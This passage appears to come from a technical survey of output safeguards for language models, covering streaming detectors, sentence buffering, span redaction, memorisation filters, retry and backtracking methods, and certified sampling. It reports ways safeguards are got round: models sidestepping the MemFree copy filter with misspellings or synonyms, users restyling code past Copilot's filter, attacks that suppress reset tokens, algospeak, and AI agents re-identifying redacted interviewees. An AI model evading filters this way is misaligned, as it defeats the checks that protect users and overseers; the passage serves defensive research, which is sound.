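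Qwen3Guard-Stream's low rate is compatible with its early stops in the human-marked test, because a detector can fire before the harm appears in answers that turn harmful and still rarely fire on answers that stay harmless. Such early stops withhold some harmless opening text from the user. A stop is false only if the answer would have stayed safe, which a developer can check by letting the model finish a sample of stopped answers without showing them to the user.

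The choice of prompts also changes the result. *FreoStream* reports average needless refusal rates of 11.4 percent with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream and 28.4 percent with the smallest version. GPT-5 judged whether each final answer was a needless refusal, so these figures may include refusals that the protected model wrote itself.

*FreoStream* uses forecasting to cancel false alarms rather than to raise alarms early. When its fast detector flags a token, a second component summarizes how the text will probably continue and reasons about the reply as a whole. The system blocks the reply only if both components classify it as unsafe. Adding the second component reduced needless refusals from 28.7 to 7.2 percent, while the share of successful attacks rose only from 12.0 to 12.5 percent. But the reply continues while the second component writes up to 1,024 tokens, so a product must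 hold the text back until that check finishes if users are never to see unsafe text in the meantime.

A model's activations may make forecasting easier. *AERIC* (2026) notes that they contain information about what comes next that a reader can't fully recover from the text. Its probe measures whether the activations have drifted towards an unsafe continuation, compared with safe behaviour on the same kind of prompt. It distinguished implicitly harmful dialogues from safe ones better than a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream did. A detector that waits for explicit harm has the least evidence in such dialogues.

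Buffering output reduces the need to forecast harm. If a product can hold back 40 tokens, a detector that checks only the text already written can flag harm up to 40 tokens late without the user seeing it, and it never stops an answer over something the model hasn't written. Forecasting is most useful where a delay is unacceptable, as in a live voice conversation.

### Holding back a sentence at a time

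*SentGuard* holds back each sentence until a detector has checked everything up to the end of it and passed it. The detector does this while the model writes the next sentence. Its training data contains 62,000 full and partial conversations, with extra examples from around the point where each unsafe answer turns unsafe. Including the partial conversations raised the share of unsafe answers caught within two sentences from 61 to 89 percent on one benchmark.

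Across five benchmarks, *SentGuard* caught an average of 90.5 percent of unsafe answers within two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.4 percent of safe ones at some point. In the same paper, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream averaged about 70 and 9.3 percent on the same measures. Even 7.4 percent would be high for a general product, though these benchmarks contain many sensitive topics. In the *PGuard* tests on everyday requests, Qwen3Guard-Stream stopped as few as 0.12 percent of harmless answers.

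Checking each piece of text while the model writes the next keeps the delay small. An average answer in the SentGuard tests had 160 tokens in 16 pieces, and each check took 36 milliseconds. If the model paused for every check, the checks would add 16 × 36 = 576 milliseconds. When checking and writing overlap, only the last check adds time, as long as the model takes at least 36 milliseconds to write each piece. At 160 tokens a second, a ten-token piece takes 62.5 milliseconds, so the added delay is 36 milliseconds. At 320 tokens a second, the model writes faster than the detector can check, and the added delay rises to about 103 milliseconds. The user must also wait for the first piece, which takes a fifth of a second at 50 tokens a second.

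This kind of buffer releases each sentence as soon as it passes, so it can't take back a sentence that the detector misjudged. If harm starts in the first sentence and the detector recognises it only in the second, the user has already seen the first. Holding back two sentences would prevent this, but the user would wait longer. The 90.5 percent figure doesn't show how often the detector recognises harm one sentence late, because it also includes sentences from the start of the answer.

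Checks at fixed intervals also need a buffer. *PGuard* can score every tenth token to save computation, which increases the lag by up to nine tokens. *PGuard* describes this as acceptable because most risks develop over phrases and passages. But a phone number can fit within nine tokens, so a product that must withhold phone numbers needs a buffer of at least nine tokens.

A second check also takes time, but it can remove many false alarms. In a test with ordinary requests, *PGuard*'s probe flagged 0.215 percent of answers, and only those went to a slower model that reasons before it decides. After this review, the system blocked 0.056 percent. The slower model doesn't review answers that the probe passed, so it can't catch harm that the probe missed.

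A system can enforce rules about exact text without statistical estimates. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (2026) presents a release rule that gives the same result on streamed text as a specified check on buffered text. The guarantee holds only for a narrow policy that the developer has declared in advance. The rule doesn't forecast risk, and it doesn't account for paraphrase or context as a trained detector can. It could suit a list of forbidden strings, but not a general ban on dangerous instructions.

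### Showing the text first

Some products show users text before they finish checking it. One of the two AWS modes described earlier does this, and Microsoft has offered a similar setting, called an asynchronous filter, for the OpenAI models it hosts. The filter runs alongside the stream, and Microsoft warns in its documentation that users may see harmful passages before the filter stops the output. Microsoft has promised a signal within about 1,000 characters of the offending text. That is about 250 tokens of English, which takes five seconds to generate at 50 tokens a second.

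If such a system only stops the stream, the harmful passage stays on the screen. Several chat products have also erased the answer. In February 2023, the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose published a conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot in which it wrote a list of destructive acts, including hacking into computers and spreading propaganda. The message was then replaced by a statement that the chatbot didn't know how to discuss the topic, but Roose had already read enough of the list to describe it in print.

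DeepSeek's app behaved the same way in January 2025. The Guardian reported that a user in Mexico asked it whether free speech was a legitimate right in China. He saw the model mention the crackdown on protests in Hong Kong and the persecution of human rights lawyers in its visible reasoning, then begin an answer. The app then deleted the text and suggested talking about maths, coding and logic instead. By then, the user had seen most of what the deletion was meant to hide.

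Li, Sheng and colleagues describe this as the result of showing an answer immediately but checking it only when it is complete. The product then has no buffer, and d runs from the first harmful token to the end of the answer. If harm begins at token 200 of a 1,000-token answer, the user can see 800 harmful tokens over 16 seconds before the check starts. Erasing the text afterwards hides it from anyone who opens the conversation later, but a user may already have read it, taken a screenshot or recorded the screen. It also doesn't help when a developer's program receives the stream, because the program may already have saved the text or acted on it.

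## Removing only the harmful words

Span redaction changes only the part of an answer that a detector has flagged. Courts and hospitals redacted documents this way long before chatbots existed, so much of the evidence comes from interviews, court judgments and medical records rather than chatbot answers.

### Finding the span and choosing its edges

A redaction system first has to find the text to remove. Some private data has a fixed format that a simple pattern can match, and some formats contain a built-in check. The last digit of a card number, for example, is calculated from the others, so a system can ignore most 16-digit numbers that aren't card numbers. *SurrogateShield* (Jathanna, 2026) describes a tool that removes personal data from users' questions before they reach a chatbot. The tool applies a similar check to US bank routing numbers, and only about one in ten random nine-digit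 numbers passes it.

Names and places have no fixed format, so the tool uses small language models to find them. On its test questions, patterns alone reached an F1 of 65 out of 100, and the full system reached 97. Jathanna set some of the detection thresholds using the same questions, so the system would probably do worse on new text.

The system must then determine where the span begins and ends. Microsoft's *Presidio Anonymizer*, the documentation for part of a free redaction tool, gives an example in which the detector recognises "Inigo" as a name but misses "Montoya", so the tool replaces only the first name. If one detector finds "Inigo" and another finds "Inigo Montoya", Presidio replaces the longer span, even if the second detector gave a lower confidence score. If two spans partly overlap, it replaces both, so "George Washington Square Park" can become a label for a person followed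 by a label for a place.

The definition of each data type also affects which words a filter removes. The personal-data filter in AWS Bedrock doesn't count "Dr." as part of a name, and it doesn't count a town on its own as an address. Under those definitions, "Dr. Reyes, the only dentist in Ashby" would become "Dr. {NAME}, the only dentist in Ashby", which still identifies her.

### What to put in its place

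Deleting the span is only one option. Here are five ways to edit a sentence from the hotel assistant's umbrella reply.

| Edit | Result |
|---|---|
| Delete | "Call Dana Reyes on before six." |
| Label | "Call Dana Reyes on {PHONE} before six." |
| Mask some characters | "Call Dana Reyes on 555-XXXX before six." |
| Substitute a stand-in | "Call Dana Reyes on 555-0187 before six." |
| Delete and repair | "Ask for Dana Reyes before six." |

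Deleting the harmful words alone breaks the sentence. Replacing them with a label such as "[phone number]" keeps the grammar roughly intact and shows what kind of information is missing, but also confirms that the original contained a phone number. Rewriting the words around the gap reads best, but it requires a model, which can introduce errors.

The stand-in looks natural but is false, so a guest who dialled it would reach a stranger or nobody. Stand-ins are therefore a poor choice for facts that a user will act on. They work better in text that somebody will study or that a program will later restore. SurrogateShield, for example, replaces the user's real details before sending a question to the chatbot, keeps an encrypted table of the replacements on the user's device, and puts the real details back into the answer. It uses the same stand-in throughout a conversation, so the chatbot can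 still tell that two sentences concern the same person. If the user asks for restaurants near their home, it changes only the house number, by two to eight, because an address in another city would make the answer useless.

Jathanna compared stand-ins with labels on 1,123 questions, scoring how similar in meaning each altered question was to the original. Questions with labels scored 81.6 percent, and questions with stand-ins scored 94.9 percent. Stand-ins were almost certain to score higher, since a false name resembles a real name more than a label does, and the scores don't show how much better the chatbot's answers were. A separate trial on 100 questions tested whether a language model could recover the original details. It recovered 1.5 percent of those replaced by labels and none of those replaced by stand-ins. Jathanna suggests that labels help an attacker by showing where to guess.

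Replacing details with labels may do little harm if the task doesn't depend on those details. Saha, Röhr and Bießmann (2026), in *Redakto*, tested several redaction strategies on legal and medical texts and found that the redacted versions were about as useful as the originals for the tasks they tried. A model can often classify a medical record without the patient's name, but it needs the address to give a guest directions.

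Presidio can also hash or encrypt a span. Hashing replaces it with a code computed from the original, so an analyst could count how often the same phone number appears without seeing it. But phone numbers are so short that an attacker could compute the codes for all ten million seven-digit numbers and look for a match, unless the system mixes a secret value into the calculation. Encryption lets anyone with the key restore the original.

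Anthropic used encryption for a different purpose in 2025, when it began showing users the reasoning that its Claude models write before they answer. If its safety systems flagged part of the reasoning, the company encrypted that part and sent it to the developer's program as a "redacted thinking" block. Neither developers nor users could read the block, but the developer could send it back with the next request so that the model could continue with its earlier reasoning intact. Encrypting the reasoning didn't remove anything harmful from the final answer, which was separate.

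### Masking or blocking

AWS lets customers choose between masking and blocking for each type of personal data, with separate settings for prompts and responses. It gives question-answering over public documents as a use for blocking, and summaries of customer-service conversations as a use for masking. This distinction is sensible because an answer based on public documents shouldn't contain a private phone number, so finding one suggests that something else has gone wrong. Customer-service conversations are full of personal details, so blocking every summary that contained one would block most summaries.

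Presidio's built-in operations include no equivalent of the block setting. It returns the edited text with a list of the changes, so a developer who wants to withhold the whole answer has to write that rule separately. But Presidio gives the developer more control over the edit, including custom replacements, while the Bedrock filter always replaces the data with the name of its type.

The records that make redaction easy to audit also contain the private data. When the Bedrock filter masks a phone number, the detection record it returns to the developer's program still includes the original number. AWS does this deliberately, so the program can use the result. If a customer has turned on logging, the logs also keep the unmasked request. A hotel could therefore hide Dana Reyes's number from guests and still expose it to everyone who can read its logs.

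### Identifying people after their names are gone

Suppose a hotel chain has 1,000 employees, and its assistant summarises a complaint about one of them. A reader who considers every employee equally likely starts with log₂(1,000), or about 10 bits, of uncertainty about who it was. A filter replaces the name with a label, but the summary still mentions a night receptionist at the harbour hotel, and only four employees fit that description. Reading the summary reduces the uncertainty to log₂(4), or 2 bits, so the remaining text supplies about eight of the ten bits needed to identify the employee.

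Two more yes-or-no details that each halve the group would identify the person. Even without them, the four may not be equally likely. If the reader has heard gossip that makes one of them 90 percent likely, only about 0.6 bits of uncertainty remain. The filter can't account for such gossip, so it can't calculate how anonymous its output is.

Charpentier and Lison (2025), in *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation*, measured how much an attacker's background knowledge matters. They used a small language model to fill in personal details that people had removed from 127 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. For each gap, the system searched a collection of documents for relevant passages and based its guess on them. It put each guess into the text before moving on, so that a correct guess could help with the next.

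With general material such as legal reports and case summaries, the model recovered 5 to 8 percent of direct identifiers, such as names, and 11 to 16 percent of indirect ones, such as dates and places. With access to the original judgments, it recovered 67 to 82 percent of direct identifiers. Labels therefore protected names fairly well, but only from an attacker who couldn't find the source text. If a chatbot redacts a document that is published elsewhere, a reader may need only a search engine to undo the redaction.

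An attacker can identify someone without working out every removed word. Anthropic has published 1,250 anonymised interviews in which professionals describe how they use AI. In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026), Li, Wen and Li selected 53 interviews for which an AI agent with web search had already found the likely interviewee, or a small group that included that person. They redacted or rewrote these interviews in several ways, then had three AI agents try to identify the interviewees again. They also measured how much of the interviews' research content a model could still recover after the edits.

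| Method | Interviewees identified, out of 53 | Research content kept |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 26 to 40 | 96 percent |
| One rewrite by a language model, with brief instructions | 11 to 18 | 87 percent |
| Repeated rewriting, a method from 2025 | 10 to 12 | 66 percent |
| AURA, the new method | 0 to 7 | 72 to 76 percent |
| Strict differential privacy | 0 | 0 percent |

Differential privacy adds calculated randomness to the text, and its strictest setting here destroyed all the content. AURA first has a model with web search list the details that could identify the speaker. Another model rewrites the interview until a simulated attacker can no longer infer those details. Comparing the original with this rewrite shows which spans need to change. AURA then writes several sets of replacements for only those spans in the original and chooses the set that leaks least. If two sets tie, it keeps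 the one that preserves more content.

Much of the difference in results came from the choice of spans. When AURA looked only for eight standard attributes, such as age, occupation and place of birth, the agents identified between 3 and 14 interviewees. Details that no standard list would include, such as an unusual combination of hobby and research topic, can identify a person.

These 53 interviews were the hardest cases, about 4 percent of the collection, so the results don't imply that an agent could identify half the people in ordinary redacted texts. There was also no way to confirm who the interviewees were without asking them.

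Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, avoided the second problem by creating interviews whose subjects' identities they knew. A language model wrote 822 interviews based on public information about real people who had answered questions on Reddit under their own names. Reviewers then removed all personal names, as well as details such as the titles of a speaker's own books. The best AI agents still identified 47 to 48 percent of the subjects.

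To test further redaction, Wen and Li chose 143 interviews whose subjects at least one model had identified. Twelve model configurations identified an average of 75.1 percent of these subjects before the redaction. After Presidio masked the remaining names of organisations, places and similar details, the average fell to 62.0 percent, but at least one model still identified the subject in 85.3 percent of the interviews. Presidio changed only 0.42 percent of the characters, because most of the identifying information was in ordinary phrases, such as a job description next to a project and a period of time.

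Choosing the spans more carefully helped here too. Wen and Li trained a small model on records of successful attacks to find the passages that had led to an identification. Redacting the passages it selected removed 2.64 percent of the text and reduced the attacks' average success rate to 35.1 percent. Replacing true details with plausible false ones changed even less text and reduced the success rate about as much, to 34.2 percent. But some models detected that the false details contradicted the rest of the interview, treated them as transcription errors, and still identified the right person. Wen and Li also warn that a misled attacker may name an innocent person, which would only move the harm to someone else.

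The subjects in this test were unusually visible online, and the models had instructions to identify them, so the figures are not estimates for the general public. A single chatbot answer also contains far less detail than an interview, but a long session may contain just as much. A filter that masks names one answer at a time will leave most of that detail in place.

### Text that a model has memorised

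Language models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data, including private or copyrighted text. A filter can detect this by comparing the output with the text the model must not repeat. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, has had an optional filter like this since 2022. According to GitHub's description, quoted in *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models* (Wei, Shi and colleagues, 2024), the filter compared each suggestion and its surrounding code, about 150 characters in all, with public code. If it found a match or near match in that span, Copilot withheld the whole suggestion.

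Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, developed a finer-grained filter called MemFree to study the limits of this approach. Before the model outputs each token, MemFree checks whether the token would complete a run of ten tokens that also appears in the training data. If so, the filter blocks that token and the model selects another. To make this check fast, MemFree stores the forbidden runs in a Bloom filter, a compact table that sometimes reports a false match but never misses a real one. A table of the runs that appeared more than once in an 800-gigabyte training set took up 1.6 gigabytes.

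MemFree prevents every exact copy of a run of tokens in its table, but near copies get through. The model only has to change one token in every ten to avoid a match. In a memorised passage of 50 tokens, it could change five and keep the other 45, and most readers would recognise the result as a copy. In the experiments, models made such changes without being instructed to evade the filter. When MemFree blocked the most likely token, they often continued with a misspelling, different punctuation or a synonym, and then returned to the memorised text.

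Copilot's filter had similar gaps. It missed memorised code when the model changed capital letters or spacing, and users could get past it by asking for the same code in a different style. When Ippolito and colleagues counted near copies as well as exact ones, they found up to twice as much memorised text in undefended models. They chose the threshold for a near copy by inspecting examples, and they caution that it may count too many cases or too few.

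Wei and colleagues then compared MemFree with other ways to stop a model from repeating protected text. Their benchmark, CoTaEval, gives a model the beginning of a news article or book passage and scores how closely its continuation matches the original on eight measures, from exact copying to similarity of meaning. A method's "win rate" is the probability that it beats another randomly chosen method on a random example and measure. The benchmark also tests whether the model can still state the facts in the protected text, since copyright doesn't cover facts.

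No method did well on every measure. For news articles that a small Llama 2 model had memorised, MemFree's win rate was 24.8 percent, barely above the unprotected model's 19.6 percent. An instruction not to violate copyright reached 54.1 percent. The best retraining method, which tries to make the model forget the articles, reached 66.2 percent, but the model's score on factual questions about them fell from 40.5 to 28.3. When the articles were instead part of the prompt, as happens when a chatbot searches the web, MemFree reached 62.8 percent with a larger Llama 2 model, compared with 28.4 percent for the instruction.

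*Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes BloomScrub, a later method that finds copied passages and rewrites them. BloomScrub compares each 25-character stretch of a finished answer with a Bloom filter of the protected text, ignoring differences in capitals, spacing and punctuation, and joins overlapping matches into longer quotations. If any quotation exceeds a set length, it instructs a language model to rewrite the answer with the quotations reworded, then checks again. If several attempts fail, it can refuse to answer.

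They measured the longest passage that each method let a model copy from the original, in characters, on two collections of news articles.

| Method | First collection | Second collection |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 542 | 314 |
| Instruction not to copy | 542 | 575 |
| MemFree | 73 | 164 |
| BloomScrub | 54 | 50 |

The instruction failed badly in the worst case, even though it had raised the average win rate in the 2024 comparison. A developer worried about a lawsuit over one long quotation should therefore check the longest copies as well as the average. BloomScrub also left the model's score on factual questions almost unchanged, while MemFree lowered it by two or three points.

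The guarantee covers exact quotations above the chosen length but not close paraphrases, and it depends on the option to refuse. On the second collection, a method that steers the model away from the protected text while it writes had an average win rate of 65 percent, compared with 53 percent for BloomScrub, because the average includes looser kinds of similarity.

Allowing for small differences catches more copies than exact matching does, but any fixed limit still misses some. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) counted two passages as near copies if up to five edits turned one into the other. This test missed some clearly memorised passages because their punctuation and formatting differed. A higher limit would catch them but also flag more innocent resemblances.

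*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) reduces copying without a list of protected text by pairing a capable model with a weaker one trained only on public-domain and openly licensed writing. At each step, the system combines the two models' probabilities while limiting how far the whole answer can depart from what the weaker model would write. In tests on material that included passages from 16 copyrighted novels, this removed up to 75 percent of the difference in copying between the two models and kept the text nearly as fluent as the capable model's. The method needs access to both models' probabilities, and because it never removes a specific passage, nobody can identify the text it suppressed.

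### When people change the words

Social media platforms had trouble with word-level filters long before chatbots did. After Instagram restricted hashtags that promoted eating disorders, people in those communities moved to misspelt versions. TikTok users write "unalive" instead of "kill" because they expect the platform to suppress posts containing "kill". People often call such words "algospeak". Moderators can ban each new spelling, but users can invent another, and the list of banned words gradually takes in more innocent ones. Bans can also affect people with good reasons to discuss a subject, such as those recovering from an eating disorder.

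A chatbot user has even more freedom, because the model can adopt new vocabulary as soon as the user explains it. A filter based on meaning handles this better than a word list. But if it removes only the words it flags as harmful, the rest of the answer may still convey the harmful idea.

Redaction works best for information that is worthless unless it is exact. A thief can't use a card number, account number or password with one wrong character. These also tend to have a recognisable format, and removing one rarely spoils the rest of an answer. The main risks are that the model writes the information in an unusual form that the redaction pattern doesn't match, or that so few possible values remain after redaction that someone can try them all.

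A paraphrase of a dangerous procedure is as useful as the original, and a description that fits only one person identifies them as well as their name would. A filter can remove every word on its list from such a text without making it any safer. The developer must then either have a model rewrite the whole passage or withhold the answer.

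## Generating the answer again

Regenerating an answer can preserve the useful part that blocking would withhold, since a model that gives out Dana Reyes's phone number once may well send the guest to the front desk on the next try. The same model can start over or return to an earlier point in its draft, or a different model can answer. Each method produces more text, and a detector can miss harm in any of it.

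### What retries do to leakage

Suppose a detector checks finished drafts. Let p be the probability that a draft is harmful, t the detector's sensitivity and f its false positive rate. The probability that a draft passes is

a = p(1 − t) + (1 − p)(1 − f)

The first term covers harmful drafts that the detector misses, and the second covers harmless drafts that it correctly passes. If the system blocks flagged drafts, a fraction p(1 − t) of requests get a harmful answer. If it retries until a draft passes, every request gets an answer, and the fraction that get a harmful one is

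p(1 − t) / a

With a limit of n drafts, this fraction is multiplied by 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ, the chance that at least one draft passes.

With a detector that has t = 0.95 and f = 0.01, blocking and unlimited retries each let a harmful answer through about 0.05 percent of the time for an ordinary request with p = 0.01. Their rates differ widely for an attack that makes the model write harmful drafts 90 percent of the time.

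| Policy at p = 0.9 | Harmful answer | Harmless answer | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the first flagged draft | 4.5 percent | 10 percent | 86 percent |
| Up to two drafts | 8 percent | 18 percent | 73 percent |
| Up to three drafts | 12 percent | 26 percent | 63 percent |
| Retry until a draft passes | 31 percent | 69 percent | 0 percent |

Under every policy, 31 percent of the answers that reach the user are harmful. Blocking lets fewer harmful answers through because it usually delivers no answer. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), a paper on selecting training data for mathematical reasoning, derives an equivalent result: the share of wrong solutions among those that pass a checker depends on the model's ability and the checker's error rate, but not on the number of attempts.

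A developer who puts the average p for all traffic into the formula will underestimate the leakage with retries. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests are attacks with p = 0.9, and p is 0.001 for the rest. The average p is about 1 percent, so the formula predicts about 5 harmful answers with or without retries. The true figures are 5 under blocking and 32 under unlimited retries, because almost all the harmful drafts come from the attacks.

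Each flag also makes it more likely that the request is an attack. In the same traffic, a request has a 44 percent chance of being an attack if the detector flags the first draft, and a 98 percent chance if it flags the second too. A second draft therefore helps many innocent users, but so few of them are flagged twice that a third would help almost none.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found a similar pattern in code. They had language models write programs until one passed a short set of tests, then ran a longer set to check whether it worked. Tasks that needed more attempts tended to be harder, so the programs that eventually passed were more likely to be wrong. When they included a penalty for wrong programs, the best limit was often five attempts or fewer, and for a weak model it could be zero. The models they tested are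 now old, but the argument applies to any checker that sometimes passes a bad result.

The same reasoning gives a rule for safety. If a harmless answer is worth v and a harmful one does harm h, another draft is worth generating only if

(1 − p)(1 − f)v > p(1 − t)h

This holds at p = 0.01 unless the harm is about 2,000 times the value of a good answer, but at p = 0.9 it fails once the harm is a little over twice that value. Even this comparison overstates the value of retrying, because a harmless reply to an attack is usually a refusal, which is worth little more than a block.

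Users can also retry themselves. If being blocked has no consequences, someone who sends the attack ten times has a 37 percent chance of getting at least one harmful answer. Unlimited automatic retries give them almost the same chance with a single request, because the system generates an average of about seven drafts before one passes.

### When the same mistake repeats

These calculations assume that drafts are independent and that the detector's errors on them are independent too. Real errors often depend on the request.

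Suppose the detector misses every harmful draft for one attack in twenty and catches every harmful draft for the others. Its average sensitivity is still 0.95, but unlimited retries now leak 4.5 percent, the same as blocking. The figure in the table is 31 percent because each new draft gives the detector another chance to miss harmful output it would usually catch.

Retrying loses its main benefit when false positives are correlated across drafts. If errors are independent, one retry reduces the share of harmless requests that get no answer from 1 percent to 0.01 percent. But if the detector reacts to the topic, it will flag every draft answering a nurse who asks about overdoses. Anthropic warns developers that resending a refused request to the same model usually leads to another refusal, which suggests that its classifiers' verdicts depend heavily on the request.

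Drafts also stop being independent if the system uses the detector's verdict to guide the rewrite. The model may then remove the harm, or only the features that the detector reacts to. A developer who evaluates the rewrites with the same detector can't tell the two apart. The regenerated output needs a separate judge, preferably one that wasn't used to choose the rewrite or train the model that produced it.

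### Going back part of the way

If harmful text begins at token 600 of a long answer, starting over discards 600 tokens, which take 12 seconds to write at 50 tokens a second. Going back 40 tokens discards less than a second of writing. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) makes this argument against full restarts, which can discard pages of good text because of one toxic phrase.

The drawback is that the text before the rollback point still affects what comes next. If an answer has already introduced a dangerous recipe and listed the equipment, p may be close to 0.9 for every continuation, even if it was low when the user sent the request. Retries from that point will then leak as they do in the table.

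An early method avoided this by starting the answer over. *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) trained small open models to write a reset token when they detected that their draft was unsafe. The model then began a new answer, and the system deleted everything before the token from the final output. The abandoned draft remained in the model's context while it wrote the replacement.

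On 1,033 prompts that invited harmful answers, the share of unsafe answers fell from 5.3 to 1.5 percent for Llama-3-8B, and from 10.6 to 6.1 percent for the smaller Gemma-2-2B. The same classifier, Llama Guard 2, selected the training examples and labeled these answers as safe or unsafe, so part of the improvement may be specific to that classifier.

Showing the models examples of resets was not enough, as Llama then reset on only 0.2 percent of the test prompts. A second stage trained it to prefer answers that recovered from an unsafe start over answers that continued, and to avoid resetting good drafts. After that, it reset on 49.9 percent of the prompts. Many of these resets were false alarms, since far fewer than half of the baseline's answers were unsafe. These resets added about a second to the average wait for the first useful word. The models almost never reset on ordinary requests.

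The method also helped against attacks but did not stop them. An attack that forces the model to begin with a compliant phrase succeeded 85 percent of the time against the ordinary Llama model and 2.6 percent of the time against the trained one. Another, designed to suppress the reset token, still succeeded 21 percent of the time. When the researchers sampled ten answers to each prompt, the trained model still gave at least one unsafe answer for 16 percent of prompts, compared with 66 percent for the ordinary model.

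*CARE* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) hides the latest 40 tokens from the user while an outside detector checks the text every 20 tokens. If the detector finds harm, the system deletes the hidden tokens, restores the model's internal state to the point before them, and tries again, up to five times.

Rollback with ordinary resampling reduced the share of test prompts that got harmful answers only slightly, from 12.28 percent for the model alone to 10.06 percent. The rate fell to 4.53 percent when the system first had the model criticise what it had written, starting with an apology, and put that criticism in place of the deleted text. Both versions used the same detector, so the difference came from the way the model continued. Quality fell slightly, with the answers beating those of a reference model 56 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent under ordinary resampling.

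The criticism becomes part of the answer, so a reader may see a confident opening followed by an apology for something that isn't there. Hu and colleagues, however, describe the process as invisible to the user.

They also compared more retries with longer rollbacks. With a 20-token buffer, the harmful share levelled off at about 4.5 percent as the retry limit rose from one to 28. A single retry with a 60-token buffer reduced it to about 1 percent, with a delay of about 120 tokens. A longer buffer removes more of the text that leads towards the harm and lets the detector check more text before the user sees it. If a flagged passage keeps turning harmful, the system should therefore roll back further before it retries from the same point.

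A probe might help to choose that point. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) took 500 requests with partial answers that were still safe and generated eight continuations of each. The higher the probe's score at the end of the safe text, the larger the share of continuations that became unsafe. A system could use such scores to find the latest point from which most continuations are likely to be safe.

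*Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2026) trains the model to choose for itself how far back to delete. When the model detects harm in its own text, it writes one marker for the type of harm and another for the number of tokens to delete. Software removes those tokens from the output, and the model continues writing. The deleted text stays in the model's context, as in the reset method.

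They created training examples by inserting harmful passages into good answers, so they knew exactly where each passage began and how the answer should continue. They then had the model generate its own answers and rewarded it according to a critic's judgement. A clean answer or a successful correction scored 1, a failed correction −0.2, an unnecessary deletion −0.5, and harm left in place −1. If corrections always succeed, deletion has the higher expected reward once the chance of harm exceeds 3/7, or about 43 percent. A developer who wanted a more cautious model could raise the penalty for uncorrected harm.

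After this training, harmful requests succeeded 1 to 2 percent of the time across five small open models, down from 24 to 28 percent. Attacks that place malicious instructions after a harmless beginning succeeded 3 to 7 percent of the time, down from 68 to 81 percent. Scores on general knowledge and mathematics hardly changed. When the critic used in training was 82 percent accurate instead of about 98 percent, ordinary harmful requests still succeeded only 2 to 4 percent of the time.

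Sel and colleagues suggest that the training also makes models less likely to write harmful text in the first place, but one of their tests indicates that this effect is small. When they stopped a trained model from deleting anything, the success rate rose from 1 to 18 percent, not far below the original model's 24 percent. Most of the protection therefore comes from the deletions, which happen only if the model recognises the harm. In a streamed answer, the deletion must also fit inside the hold-back buffer, or the user will already have seen some of the deleted text.

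Researchers disagree about whether the model should keep a record of its mistake. Zhang and colleagues thought the abandoned draft could help the model write a safer one, and their results are consistent with that. Hu and colleagues erase the draft. *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* (Cao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) points out that a streaming video generator's memory of a harmful scene makes later scenes more like it, so changing the generator's instructions doesn't remove the harm. Training may explain the difference, because the reset and deletion methods teach a model to turn away from text it can still read, while the video generator had no such training.

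### Retries with a guarantee

The methods so far depend on a detector, or on the model acting as one. In statistics, drawing samples until one meets a condition is called rejection sampling. It can provide a mathematical guarantee if the condition compares probabilities instead of relying on a detector.

Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, used it to keep specialised chatbots on their subject. Their method, VALID, pairs a capable general model L with a small guide model G, trained only on text from the permitted subject. L proposes an answer y to the prompt x. The system accepts it if

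log₂(L(y|x) / G(y)) ≤ kN

where N is the number of tokens in the answer and k is a threshold that the developer sets. If the answer fails, L proposes another, up to T times, and then the system declines.

With k = 3, the system accepts an answer only if the main model's average probability per token is at most eight times the guide's. Suppose the main model gives each token of an answer about tax fraud a probability of 1/2, while a guide trained on medical text gives each 1/32. The ratio is 16, so the system rejects the answer. If the main model also gives each token of a medical answer 1/2, but the guide gives each 1/8, the ratio is 4 and the answer passes.

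The system can only deliver an answer that meets the condition, and it has at most T chances to draw it. The probability of delivering any particular answer is therefore at most

2^(kN) × T × G(y)

For a 20-token answer about tax fraud with those guide probabilities, the limit for a single try is 2⁶⁰ × 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about one in a trillion. Four tries raise it to about four in a trillion. The limit holds for every prompt, including attacks not yet invented, because the prompt is not an input to G.

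Emde and colleagues tested this on medical questions, using general-knowledge questions to represent forbidden subjects. The unrestricted model answered 73.4 percent of the medical questions correctly. With the restriction, a question counted as correct only if the right answer also passed the check. The score fell to 66.7 percent when the system had to keep the probability of each forbidden test answer below 1 in 100,000, and to 47.7 percent when the limit was 1 in 10 billion. These tests allowed one try. Allowing more tries lets more good answers through and weakens the limit only in proportion to the number of tries, T.

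The limit applies to each forbidden answer separately. A service that handles ten requests a second and keeps the probability of each forbidden answer below one in a billion would produce any given one at most about once every three years. But there are too many possible off-topic answers to add up their probabilities, so the total probability of producing one could be much higher.

The guarantee also covers whether a reply is on topic, not whether it is harmful. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax chatbot that correctly answers "Once a year" to a question about filing returns. It could give the same answer to someone who asked how often to shower, because the guide receives only the reply. A small guide also can't reliably tell good medical advice from dangerous advice in similar words. VALID could keep the hotel assistant from writing malware, but it would probably let through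 a staff phone number in an otherwise ordinary hotel reply.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) replaces the guide with a group of k models. In each round, the system draws an answer from one of the models at random and computes the probability that each model would write it. It then accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these probabilities divided by the average of all k. The developer sets s to the number of models they believe are safe, and doesn't have to know which ones they are.

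With three models and s = 2, an answer always passes if all three give it the same probability. If one model gives it a probability of 0.1 and the other two give it 0.001, it passes 3 percent of the time. After R rejected rounds, the system declines to answer. Kalai and colleagues proved that the system's probability of giving an unsafe answer is at most R times the average probability for the s safest models. If that average is one in a million and R is 5, the limit is five in a million.

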